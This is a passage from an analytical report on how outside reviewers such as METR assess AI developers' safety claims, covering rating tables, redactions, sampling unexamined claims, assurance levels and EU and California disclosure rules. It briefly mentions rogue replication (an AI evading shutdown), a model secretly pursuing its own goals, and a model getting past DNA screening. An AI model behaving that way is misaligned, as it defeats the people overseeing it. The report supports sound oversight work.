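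METR was just as open about a claim that it "did not deeply investigate" because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic treats automated AI research as an early sign that models could automate other kinds of research, such as work on weapons. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. The ratings table leaves out this limit on METR's review. It includes the claim in a longer statement that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research, which METR marked "Agree".

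METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had needed to rely only on the evidence in the original report. It still agreed, because of results from its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

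This was a reasonable way to judge the risk in May, since a reviewer should use good evidence from elsewhere. But much of that evidence came from months of public use without such reports, which Anthropic did not have when it decided to release Opus 4.6. For someone who wants to know whether Anthropic can recognise a dangerous model before release, METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence matters more than its agreement with the conclusion.

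METR also examined less because of the outside evidence. It said that without this evidence, it would probably have requested much more information, and it would have rated some issues "critical" if the answers had not provided enough evidence against the risk.

### What "Sufficient" covers

METR rates a claim's reasoning or information "Sufficient" if METR flagged no issues, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion. The middle rating means METR flagged at least one significant issue, but not one that affects the key conclusion. METR called this rating "Non-critical" in the October review and "Significant issue(s)" in the later reviews. "Critical", which none of the three reviews uses, means an issue is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion.

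These are the totals for each review. The March and May columns use the updated versions.

| Rating | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Reasoning: Sufficient | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Reasoning: significant issue | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Information: Sufficient | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Information: significant issue | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Information: not applicable | 1 | 1 | 3 |
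| METR agrees | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| METR mostly agrees | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| METR is uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reviewers can rate a claim "Sufficient" either because they checked it against records and found it sound or because they read Anthropic's account and had no objection, and the table doesn't show which.

In October, for example, METR agreed with the claim that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it "Sufficient". It raised four minor objections to Anthropic's argument. METR had tested part of the evidence itself by measuring how long a task Claude models could handle. It also accepted estimates of effective compute that it could not verify, though it said this information was especially important for the claim.

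Seven of the nine routes to catastrophe received identical ratings. METR raised a minor objection about one of them. It raised no specific problem with the other six, and readers cannot tell how closely it examined them. METR may have checked each one in detail, or it may have reasoned that a model too unreliable for complex tasks could not get far on any of these routes, so a detailed check was not worth the time. Either approach could be sensible, but they give readers different reasons for confidence. Nobody outside the process can tell how many of the 16 claims received full scrutiny.

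The ratings also don't show how many problems METR found. In its review of the February version of the Opus 4.6 report, METR listed two significant issues with the reasoning for the fourth general claim, about limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped one of the issues, but the claim's rating stayed the same.

The "Critical" rating has a different problem, because it depends on what METR believes for other reasons. If METR already has good evidence for a conclusion, even a very weak argument will not make METR disagree with it. In May, METR therefore gave Anthropic's reasoning only the middle rating, even though it considered the evidence inadequate. METR explained this prominently in the text, but someone who looked only at the table would see "Significant issue(s)" next to "Agree" and might assume that Anthropic had basically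 made its case.

METR could fix much of this by adding a column showing whether it read the developer's account of each claim, asked follow-up questions, inspected the underlying records or ran its own test. The compute estimates would then be listed as something METR asked about but could not verify. Readers could also better judge how much assurance is behind each rating. The column should take little extra work because METR already describes most of these steps elsewhere in its reviews.

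METR deserves credit for its openness, because most of the gaps described here are known only because METR disclosed them. It listed the types of evidence it had received, said when private information had influenced its opinion, and sorted its disagreements by severity. In the March review, it marked issues that it had dropped because of private messages from Anthropic. Readers can't see all of the messages, but they know that a doubt existed and that unpublished evidence removed it.

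### Which version the reviewers judged

Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them. Such revisions are good for the reports, but a review that covers only the final text can make a developer's original work look better than it was. In October, METR published a single review of the last version it had received. METR said that an earlier draft of the review had contained six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the published one, but it did not list the issues that had been dropped.

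In March, METR published reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report. METR removed two significant and six minor issues between the first review and the second, and listed each one in an appendix. This change raised the rating of one general claim, that Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. METR had objected that in the February version Anthropic focused on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and gave too little attention to other stages of training. It rated the reasoning in that version "Significant issue(s)" and mostly agreed with the claim, then rated the reasoning in the March version "Sufficient" and agreed.

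Unusually, METR wrote the updated reviews before the public had seen the revised reports. When it published the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to be updated to match the version METR had received, and promised a new review if any differences materially affected its opinions. In May, it reviewed changes that it only anticipated, then recommended that readers use the original review. That was a good choice because the updated review leaves out the miscounted survey answer, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct it.

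### Who controls what readers see

Anthropic removed some passages from the sabotage reports before publishing them, and METR judged these redactions by four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether the missing information was material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

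In October, METR found the redactions small and on balance justified. Of the redacted information, only the compute estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a statement that it had shared a compute estimate, along with some information about how the models differed. Readers therefore know that METR saw the estimate but could not verify it, and that METR agreed with keeping it secret.

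The March report had five redactions, each marked with a footnote giving the reason. METR thought that one footnote should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

However, METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the other information it had shared only in private messages. This may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where text was redacted but cannot notice a fact that was never in the report. They know about the scan's failure on 4% of the environments because METR mentioned it.

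Anthropic also had some control over METR's text. In October, a nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. METR understood informally that this review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic could request redactions and veto publication. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and said that no major conclusion depended on the missing information. There were no redactions in May. METR says Anthropic had a veto because the process was still a pilot, and wants Anthropic to have only the right to request redactions in future.

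Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the reports. This makes a veto less useful for hiding a bad result, because people who knew about a review would ask what had happened to it. But even an unused veto can influence reviewers if they soften a criticism to avoid a dispute. There is no sign that METR did so, and in May it published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

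### Comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5

METR first used an assurance checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025. METR tested the model to assess three kinds of danger, including what it calls "rogue replication", in which an AI system maintains its own infrastructure, acquires resources and evades shutdown. A developer may know of reasons why the results of such tests are misleading, and the checklist addressed this weakness. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

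METR disclosed less of the wording of this checklist than of the one for Anthropic, for which it published the full list of assumptions but not the answers. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted some details and specific language about the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't compare the exact questions with the developer's replies in either case.

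METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was much narrower than its reviews of the risk reports. METR had access to the model for ten business days, half the time an independent evaluation often needs according to the AEF-1 standard, and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. METR (2026) tried to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

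In the summary, METR said that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies, and had not tried to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Other people can easily omit both limits when they describe the work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes METR's summary. In the overview, Anthropic says that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". This is weaker than saying that outsiders verified the determination, but a quick reader could easily miss the difference.

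Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators that tested the model before release. The next sentence gives the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment test, so a reader might assume that METR had looked at alignment too. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* then reported Anthropic's statement that the model had been thoroughly tested, including by outsiders such as METR and Frontier Design. It also quoted Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. METR had said it did not assess claims of this kind.

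## How a final assessment should count claims nobody examined

After examining 10 of the 40 claims in the constructed submission, the reviewer still has to reach a conclusion about the whole model, and that conclusion may depend on some of the other 30. METR was in this position when it accepted estimates of effective compute that it could not verify. A reviewer can accept an unexamined claim as a stated assumption, discount it, estimate its reliability from the claims they did examine, or leave it out and check whether the conclusion still holds.

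### Four treatments of the same claim

For example, one claim was that the biology trial's rubric covers the steps at which novices usually fail. It had a 40% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer did not examine it because that would have taken too long.

| Treatment | What the reviewer might write | When this is defensible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept as an assumption | "If the rubric is sound, the model gives novices no serious help" | Readers can see the assumption and have some way to judge it |
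| Discount | "The trial is weak evidence, because the rubric may have gaps" | The reviewer has a reason for the size of the discount |
| Estimate from examined claims | "One in ten claims drawn at random was false, so this one may be too" | The draw was random, and the reviewer knows nothing special about this claim |
| Leave out | "The other evidence supports the conclusion without the trial" | The other evidence is strong enough |

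Every safety argument rests on assumptions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes the definition of an assurance argument in the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which includes "explicit assumptions" alongside evidence. The danger is that people repeat the conclusion without the assumptions it depends on.

A little research can also reveal that an assumption is wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers looked for counterexamples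 and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any need for stealth. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, the reviewer should at least spend an afternoon trying to refute it.

A reviewer who discounts every unexamined claim by 10% has no basis for that figure, though it may seem cautious. It is often better to weaken the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that a developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. In the biology example, the reviewer could write that novices with the model scored little better on this rubric. That is true even if the rubric is poor, and readers can see that it is a weaker claim than "no serious help".

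It is usually best to start by leaving an unexamined claim out, because this requires no guess about how reliable the claim is. If the conclusion still holds without it, the claim didn't matter much. METR did something similar in May when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence. But reviewers should leave out only reassuring claims. If a developer admits that its model found a way past DNA screening, leaving out that unchecked admission would make the model look safer.

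Leaving a claim out is also a milder test than supposing it is false. A reviewer who leaves out the claim that testers elicited the model's capabilities well doesn't know whether the scores are too low, while one who supposes the claim is false would conclude that they probably are.

### Estimating errors from a random sample

Suppose the reviewer drew the ten claims at random and found one false. The simplest estimate is that one in ten of the remaining claims is false too, which makes three. A Bayesian estimate also takes account of what the reviewer believed beforehand. A uniform prior treats every possible number of false claims, from 0 to 40, as equally likely at the start. If f of the n examined claims are false, the chance that any other claim is false is then:

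(f + 1) / (n + 2)

If a reviewer checks ten claims and finds one false, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that any given unchecked claim is false at (1 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/12. The reviewer should therefore expect 30 × 2/12 = 5 false claims among the other 30. The developer can correct the false claim the reviewer found, but that doesn't correct any of the unchecked ones.

The estimate is very uncertain. There is a 7% chance that none of the 30 unexamined claims is false and a 9% chance that more than ten are. The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior is harsh because it means expecting half of all claims to be false before examining any. If the reviewer instead expected 5% to be false, and gave that expectation as much weight as 20 examined claims, it would be like adding 20 earlier claims, one of them false, to the ten in the sample. Two of those 30 combined claims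 would be false, so the reviewer would expect two false claims among the 30 unexamined ones instead of five.

Which claims are false matters more than how many are. A random sample of ten claims includes, on average, two of the eight load-bearing claims and leaves six unexamined. If the one false claim found was minor, and load-bearing claims are as likely to be false as the others, the uniform prior gives only a 40% chance that all six are true. Even if the reviewer had found no false claims, the chance would be 65%. Ten random checks therefore don't justify much confidence in a conclusion that depends on six unexamined claims, unless the reviewer already had good reason to trust the developer.

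### Why the same sum misleads after targeted selection

The formula applies only when the examined claims resemble the rest. Suppose the reviewer chose ten claims because they looked suspicious, and again found one false. If suspicious claims are false 10% of the time and the others only 2% of the time, the reviewer should expect 0.6 false claims among the other 30, so the formula's estimate of five is far too high.

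The error can also go the other way. If the developer guessed which ten claims the reviewer would pick and rechecked them carefully, 10% of those might be false, compared with 20% of the rest, or six of the other 30. In both cases the reviewer sees one false claim in ten and can't tell from that result which case is real.

Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". An auditor may correctly find that a company controls its flagship product well, while an internal tool with broader permissions is much riskier. The finding is misleading only if someone treats the flagship as typical of the company's systems.

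Mixed selection leaves very little data for estimating errors among the unexamined claims. If the reviewer examines all eight load-bearing claims and two others at random, only those two can be used to estimate how many of the remaining 30 are false. If both are true, the uniform prior still gives an expected 7.5 false claims among the 30, but that figure comes almost entirely from the prior. These errors would matter less because none of the 30 is load-bearing, but the reviewer should still say that the number of false minor claims is unknown, and not project a rate from the eight.

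### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the reviewer has confirmed three of the eight load-bearing claims and considers each of the other five 95% likely to be true. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Confirming three claims has therefore raised the chance that all eight are true by only about 11 percentage points, from the 66% calculated earlier.

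Claims about one model are rarely independent. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of five claims. If the claims can only be false together, for example because of a faulty test setup, the chance that all five hold is 95%. If no two can be false together, the chance is 75%, which is the lowest possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this minimum the Fréchet lower bound. The reviewer calculates it by adding up the 5% doubt in each claim and subtracting the total from 100%.

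The range of possible values for the chance that all the claims hold widens quickly as doubts about individual claims grow. If five claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all hold is 33% assuming they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from zero to 80%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims depend on one another should give the range.

Because the five claims are dependent, if one turns out to be false, the reviewer should trust the other four much less, just as Anthropic's correction of one checklist answer cast doubt on the rest.

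All of this applies when a conclusion needs every claim to be true. When safeguards back each other up, like the filter and monitoring system discussed earlier, shared causes lower confidence instead of raising it.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors also check samples. Under ISA 530, the International Standard on Auditing that covers sampling, auditors who test individual transactions or balances "shall project misstatements found in the sample to the population" (UK text, published by the FRC, the country's audit regulator). Suppose an auditor checks €1 million of a company's €10 million in invoices and finds that the checked invoices are overstated by €20,000 in total. A simple projection gives an overstatement of €200,000 for all the invoices. The company can correct the €20,000, but the auditor still has to consider the roughly €180,000 projected for the unchecked invoices.

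Companies prefer to call an error a one-off. Auditors may accept this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and they must do extra work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error isn't representative of the rest. The Australian AUASB text has the same wording. AI reviewers could adopt this rule almost unchanged. If a developer says a false score was a copying mistake, the reviewer should check the other figures from the same spreadsheet before agreeing that the mistake affected nothing else.

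IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) separates the risk that a sample is misleading from "non-sampling risk", the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for some other reason. The risk that a reviewer misreads transcripts is a non-sampling risk, and reading more transcripts won't fix it. The projection of five false claims covers only the risk that the sample is misleading.

Projecting errors from a sample works better for money than for safety claims. Auditors can add up projected errors in euros and ask whether the total is material, meaning large enough to change a reader's decision. But five false claims about a model may all be trivial, or one of them may overturn the conclusion. A reviewer who projects errors should therefore do so separately for the claims the conclusion depends on and for the rest, which requires a random sample from each group.

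Under the auditing standard ISA 705, auditors who can't obtain the evidence they need can qualify their opinion, accepting the accounts except for a stated matter, or withhold an opinion altogether. Brundage and colleagues cite the standard to support the view that auditors of AI companies should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there should be a fair process for settling disputes.

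An auditor who withholds an opinion says only that they don't know, while one who draws an adverse inference treats the missing evidence as a sign that the claim is false. Which response is appropriate depends on why the claim went unexamined. If the reviewer ran out of time, that is no evidence against the developer, and the reviewer should qualify the conclusion or give none. If the developer refused to hand over ordinary test records and gave no good reason, the reviewer could reasonably count the claim as false. A short review window is harder to classify, because the developer usually sets it.

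The constructed submission suggests when a reviewer should qualify a conclusion and when to withhold it. If the reviewer couldn't examine the elicitation claims in biology, they could still give a conclusion about the other three risk areas and state that biology is an exception. If one team had used the same elicitation method in all four areas and the reviewer saw no records of it, too little examined evidence would remain to support any conclusion about overall risk.

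### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, with the latter implying more confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies. At higher levels, auditors spend more time, see more information and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
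| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas they sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
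| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the designers, and that well-studied cryptography has no hidden flaws | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

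The levels differ in how many claims auditors leave unexamined and in how deeply they examine the rest. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all aspects of the company's safety case, and at AAL-3 they directly verify all the material ones. A reviewer who fully examined only 10 of 40 claims would fall short of AAL-2.

The wording of a conclusion also changes with the assurance level. In the paper's example for AAL-1, the auditors report that they found no evidence of a dangerous capability during a three-week evaluation. In its AAL-2 example, they report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-1 conclusion may mean that the model is safe or that three weeks was too short to find the problem.

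Auditors at AAL-2 assume that the areas they sampled are representative, which reviewers can partly test. The assumption is fair if the areas were drawn at random but doubtful if they were targeted. Yet the authors mention random sampling of logs mainly as a safeguard for the highest levels. Requiring some random selection at AAL-2 would make sense, since it needs no new technology.

AAL-3 includes white-box access to all of a company's models. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is ongoing and broader than most earlier arrangements, but it excludes model architecture, so it falls short of AAL-3 in at least that respect.

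### Putting numbers on confidence in safety cases

Several researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in an entire safety case. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part concluded that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depended on evidence that the developer would notice the attack, update its safety case and shut the model down in time.

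Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims, given the evidence for each, and added some doubt about the reasoning connecting them. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion, while adding up the doubts gave zero confidence. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would have needed a probability of about 99.3%, which they thought would be extremely difficult to achieve. These components were only a fragment of a much larger safety case.

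Part of the problem is that both calculations treat every claim as necessary. Adding any uncertain claim therefore lowers the total, so a developer that splits its argument into more steps to be thorough gets a worse score. The product also assumes that the claims are independent, though the same team and budget might support the monitoring, the updating and the shutdown.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both calculations, no longer recommend them for general use. Their new method depends on why an argument has several supporting claims. If testing and code analysis look for the same flaws in different ways, having both should raise confidence, but simply multiplying the confidence in each would lower it. If every claim is necessary, adding up the doubts can still be the right choice. They also let assessors estimate the probability that each assumption is true, which is one way to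 discount an unexamined claim openly.

The main objection to such numbers is that nobody has shown they are accurate. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA review of 12 techniques, found examples in which nine gave implausible results. For two of the other three, the reviewers had no worked example to build on. Most of the evidence for the techniques consisted of illustrations their inventors had chosen. In one of the few experiments, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. When they judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point.

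Graydon and Holloway also found that a good overall score can hide missing evidence, which matters for unexamined claims. Some of the techniques use weighted averages. If a reviewer scored 39 claims at 95% and one claim with no evidence at zero, the average with equal weights would be about 93%, even if the conclusion depended on the claim with no evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. They may be right, but avoiding them doesn't show that assessors who use the method will arrive at accurate numbers. Showing that would take the kind of controlled experiment or historical study that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

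Practitioners have also complained about the effort. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying one of three numerical methods to an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take between 13 and 26 hours. On the same assumptions, an argument with 40 would take between one and a half and three hours. That is far less than the 60 person-days in the constructed review. But Diemert and Weber assume an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, which is far too short for full scrutiny. The calculation combines the reviewer's opinions of the claims and cannot replace examining them.

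Reviewers still have a reasonable case for using numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously concerned about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. A reviewer could guard against both mistakes by giving a rough numerical range for each important doubt and explaining where the range came from.

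In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and graded the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They left numbers out of the main text because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use, a difference that averaging the two grades would have hidden.

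The reviewers gave no overall level of confidence in DeepMind's argument because DeepMind had left known objections to it unresolved. Under the method they used, a claim counts as unsupported while a doubt about it remains open, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main conclusion. The developer can accept a remaining doubt, but only after assessing the risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise gives no confidence figure for its example, a safety case for "RobotCorp", because the case is too immature and still lacks some of the evidence.

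This rule is strict, and few safety arguments for current models would pass it, but it prevents reviewers from averaging away a serious doubt. The DeepMind reviewers also recommend asking the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, ideally after reviewers have written down their own answer. If the developer and the reviewers name the same unexamined claim, the reviewers should probably examine it before publishing a conclusion.

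## What laws, codes and professional standards require reviewers to report

Reviewers mostly decide for themselves what to say about the claims they didn't examine. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 requires anyone to list those claims. Under Canadian and international guidance, AI evaluators should describe what they tested and the limits of their results, but they don't need to list the claims they didn't examine.

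The duties in the European and Californian rules fall on developers. A developer may have to tell a regulator or the public what part outsiders played, but neither set of rules requires the outsiders to publish anything.

### The EU: reports to a regulator

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate each model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says these rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling a model, start a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

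The Act has few provisions on outside reviewers. When the first draft of the Code of Practice appeared, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for external audits. The Code partly fills this gap for companies that sign it, but other developers can comply with the Act in other ways.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each model. In the first draft, outside testing could also include a review of the developer's own evidence, but the final appendix leaves this out. It requires outsiders to evaluate the model, not to check the developer's claims about it. An evaluator who ran a new biology test without looking at how the developer had graded its own trial would be doing what the appendix describes.

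A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This is the closest the Code has to a rule on unexamined claims, but it applies only when nobody outside tested for a risk at all. It would not apply if an evaluator tested one claim about biological weapons and ignored nine others.

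#### What the regulator receives

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the European AI Office Model Report. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out what it must contain. Besides the five random samples from each evaluation, several items concern outside reviewers or the assumptions behind the developer's argument:

- any available reports by the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
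- the reasons for choosing those evaluators, or for having none
- the access and other resources that the evaluators received
- whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release the model
- the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would stop holding

Under the Code, developers attach "any available reports" from evaluators, so a developer would have nothing to attach if an evaluator gave its findings in a meeting and never wrote them up. The Code also doesn't prescribe what an evaluator's report should contain, so a two-page summary could count as much as a detailed account of every test.

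The list of conditions could reveal some assumptions that nobody outside the developer has checked. For example, a developer might write that its argument would fail if testers had elicited the model's abilities poorly. But it wouldn't have to say whether any outsider had examined the elicitation, so the AI Office would know that the argument depended on it but not that it was unexamined.

The access rule is more useful, because it can expose a rushed review. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, and AEF-1 uses the same figure. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic did not necessarily break the Code, since the figure is only an example and both companies may have relied on other evaluators too. But if a developer counts such a review towards its duties,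 the AI Office should be able to see how short it was.

Developers can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after the deadline if they send an interim report on time and the Office considers them to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain how evaluators influenced the decision to release the model, but it need not include what the evaluators wrote. The Office may therefore not receive the evaluators' own words until about three weeks after the public began using the model.

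Developers must also update the Model Report when something seriously weakens their safety argument, and keep a changelog of how and why they changed it. This would help with a problem in METR's October 2025 review, where readers could not see which objections had disappeared as Anthropic revised its text. But the changelog covers only updates to the Model Report, so it would not show how a developer revised its drafts before submission.

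#### The AI Office is a reviewer too

The AI Office can examine some of the developer's claims itself, for instance by asking for more test records. The Code can't require the Office to publish which claims it examined, because the Code binds only the companies that sign it.

The Office will not have enough staff to check everything. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 developers, but still recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development, because its staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines.

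#### What the public sees

Signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. It doesn't have to mention outside evaluators, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this limited disclosure for significantly reducing public scrutiny.

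Evaluators may be able to publish their own findings. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data and following the signatory's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

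Anthropic had far more control than this over METR's reviews in March and May 2026, because it could have vetoed them entirely. But the 30-day limit protects people who test a model already on the market. For evaluators who work before release, the Code says only that including their reports in the Model Report should leave them in control of publishing their findings. It doesn't expressly forbid a contract that gives the developer a veto.

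### California: reports to the public

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Like the EU rules, it regulates developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites, whereas the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators.

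The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every developer of a frontier model to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. They must publish these summaries by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

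None of these four items is a list of claims that outsiders did not examine. The word "extent" could still make a difference. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes the duty as saying whether third-party evaluators were involved, but the statute asks for more than a yes or no. Consider three ways in which a developer might describe METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5:

1. "METR evaluated the model before release."
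2. "METR tested the model's capabilities for ten business days, using five tasks."
3. "METR tested the model's capabilities for ten business days, using five tasks. It did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties or whether we complied with our own thresholds."

The first version omits extent, so it arguably doesn't satisfy the law's wording. The second probably does. Only the third prevents a reader from assuming that METR had confirmed the developer's claims about behaviour, and a developer could reasonably argue that the law doesn't require it to disclose that much. Even the third version lists subjects rather than individual claims.

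The law also doesn't appear to require outside evaluation, since Davis Wright Tremaine refers to the involvement of evaluators "if any". A developer that used none could presumably just say so. Developers can meet the disclosure duties by publishing a system card, and they can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

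A reader in California may therefore learn less detail than the AI Office but learn it at release. Someone could read everything that both sets of rules require and still not find out whether an outsider had checked a particular claim, such as the claim that a biology trial's rubric was sound.

### Audits by law and audits by promise

Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits of large developers from 2028. An audit suits a list of unexamined claims better than an evaluation does, because auditors begin with what a company has claimed or promised, while evaluators often begin with a test they want to run. But a duty to undergo an audit is separate from a duty to publish its scope. An annual audit may be most useful to outsiders if the scope is published too.

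In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed for breaking a promise to the government but would not be breaking the law.

### Guidance written for evaluators

Guidance for evaluators goes into much more detail than the laws about what a report should contain. Canada's innovation ministry published ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. It proposes that every evaluation report should at least include:

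- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it applies to
- what the evaluators measured and how
- the version and settings of the model they tested
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

A test that represents an ordinary user asking a question once provides little evidence about how a model would respond to a criminal who rephrases the same request hundreds of times. If the report states which of these users the test represents, readers can see that the other case remains untested.

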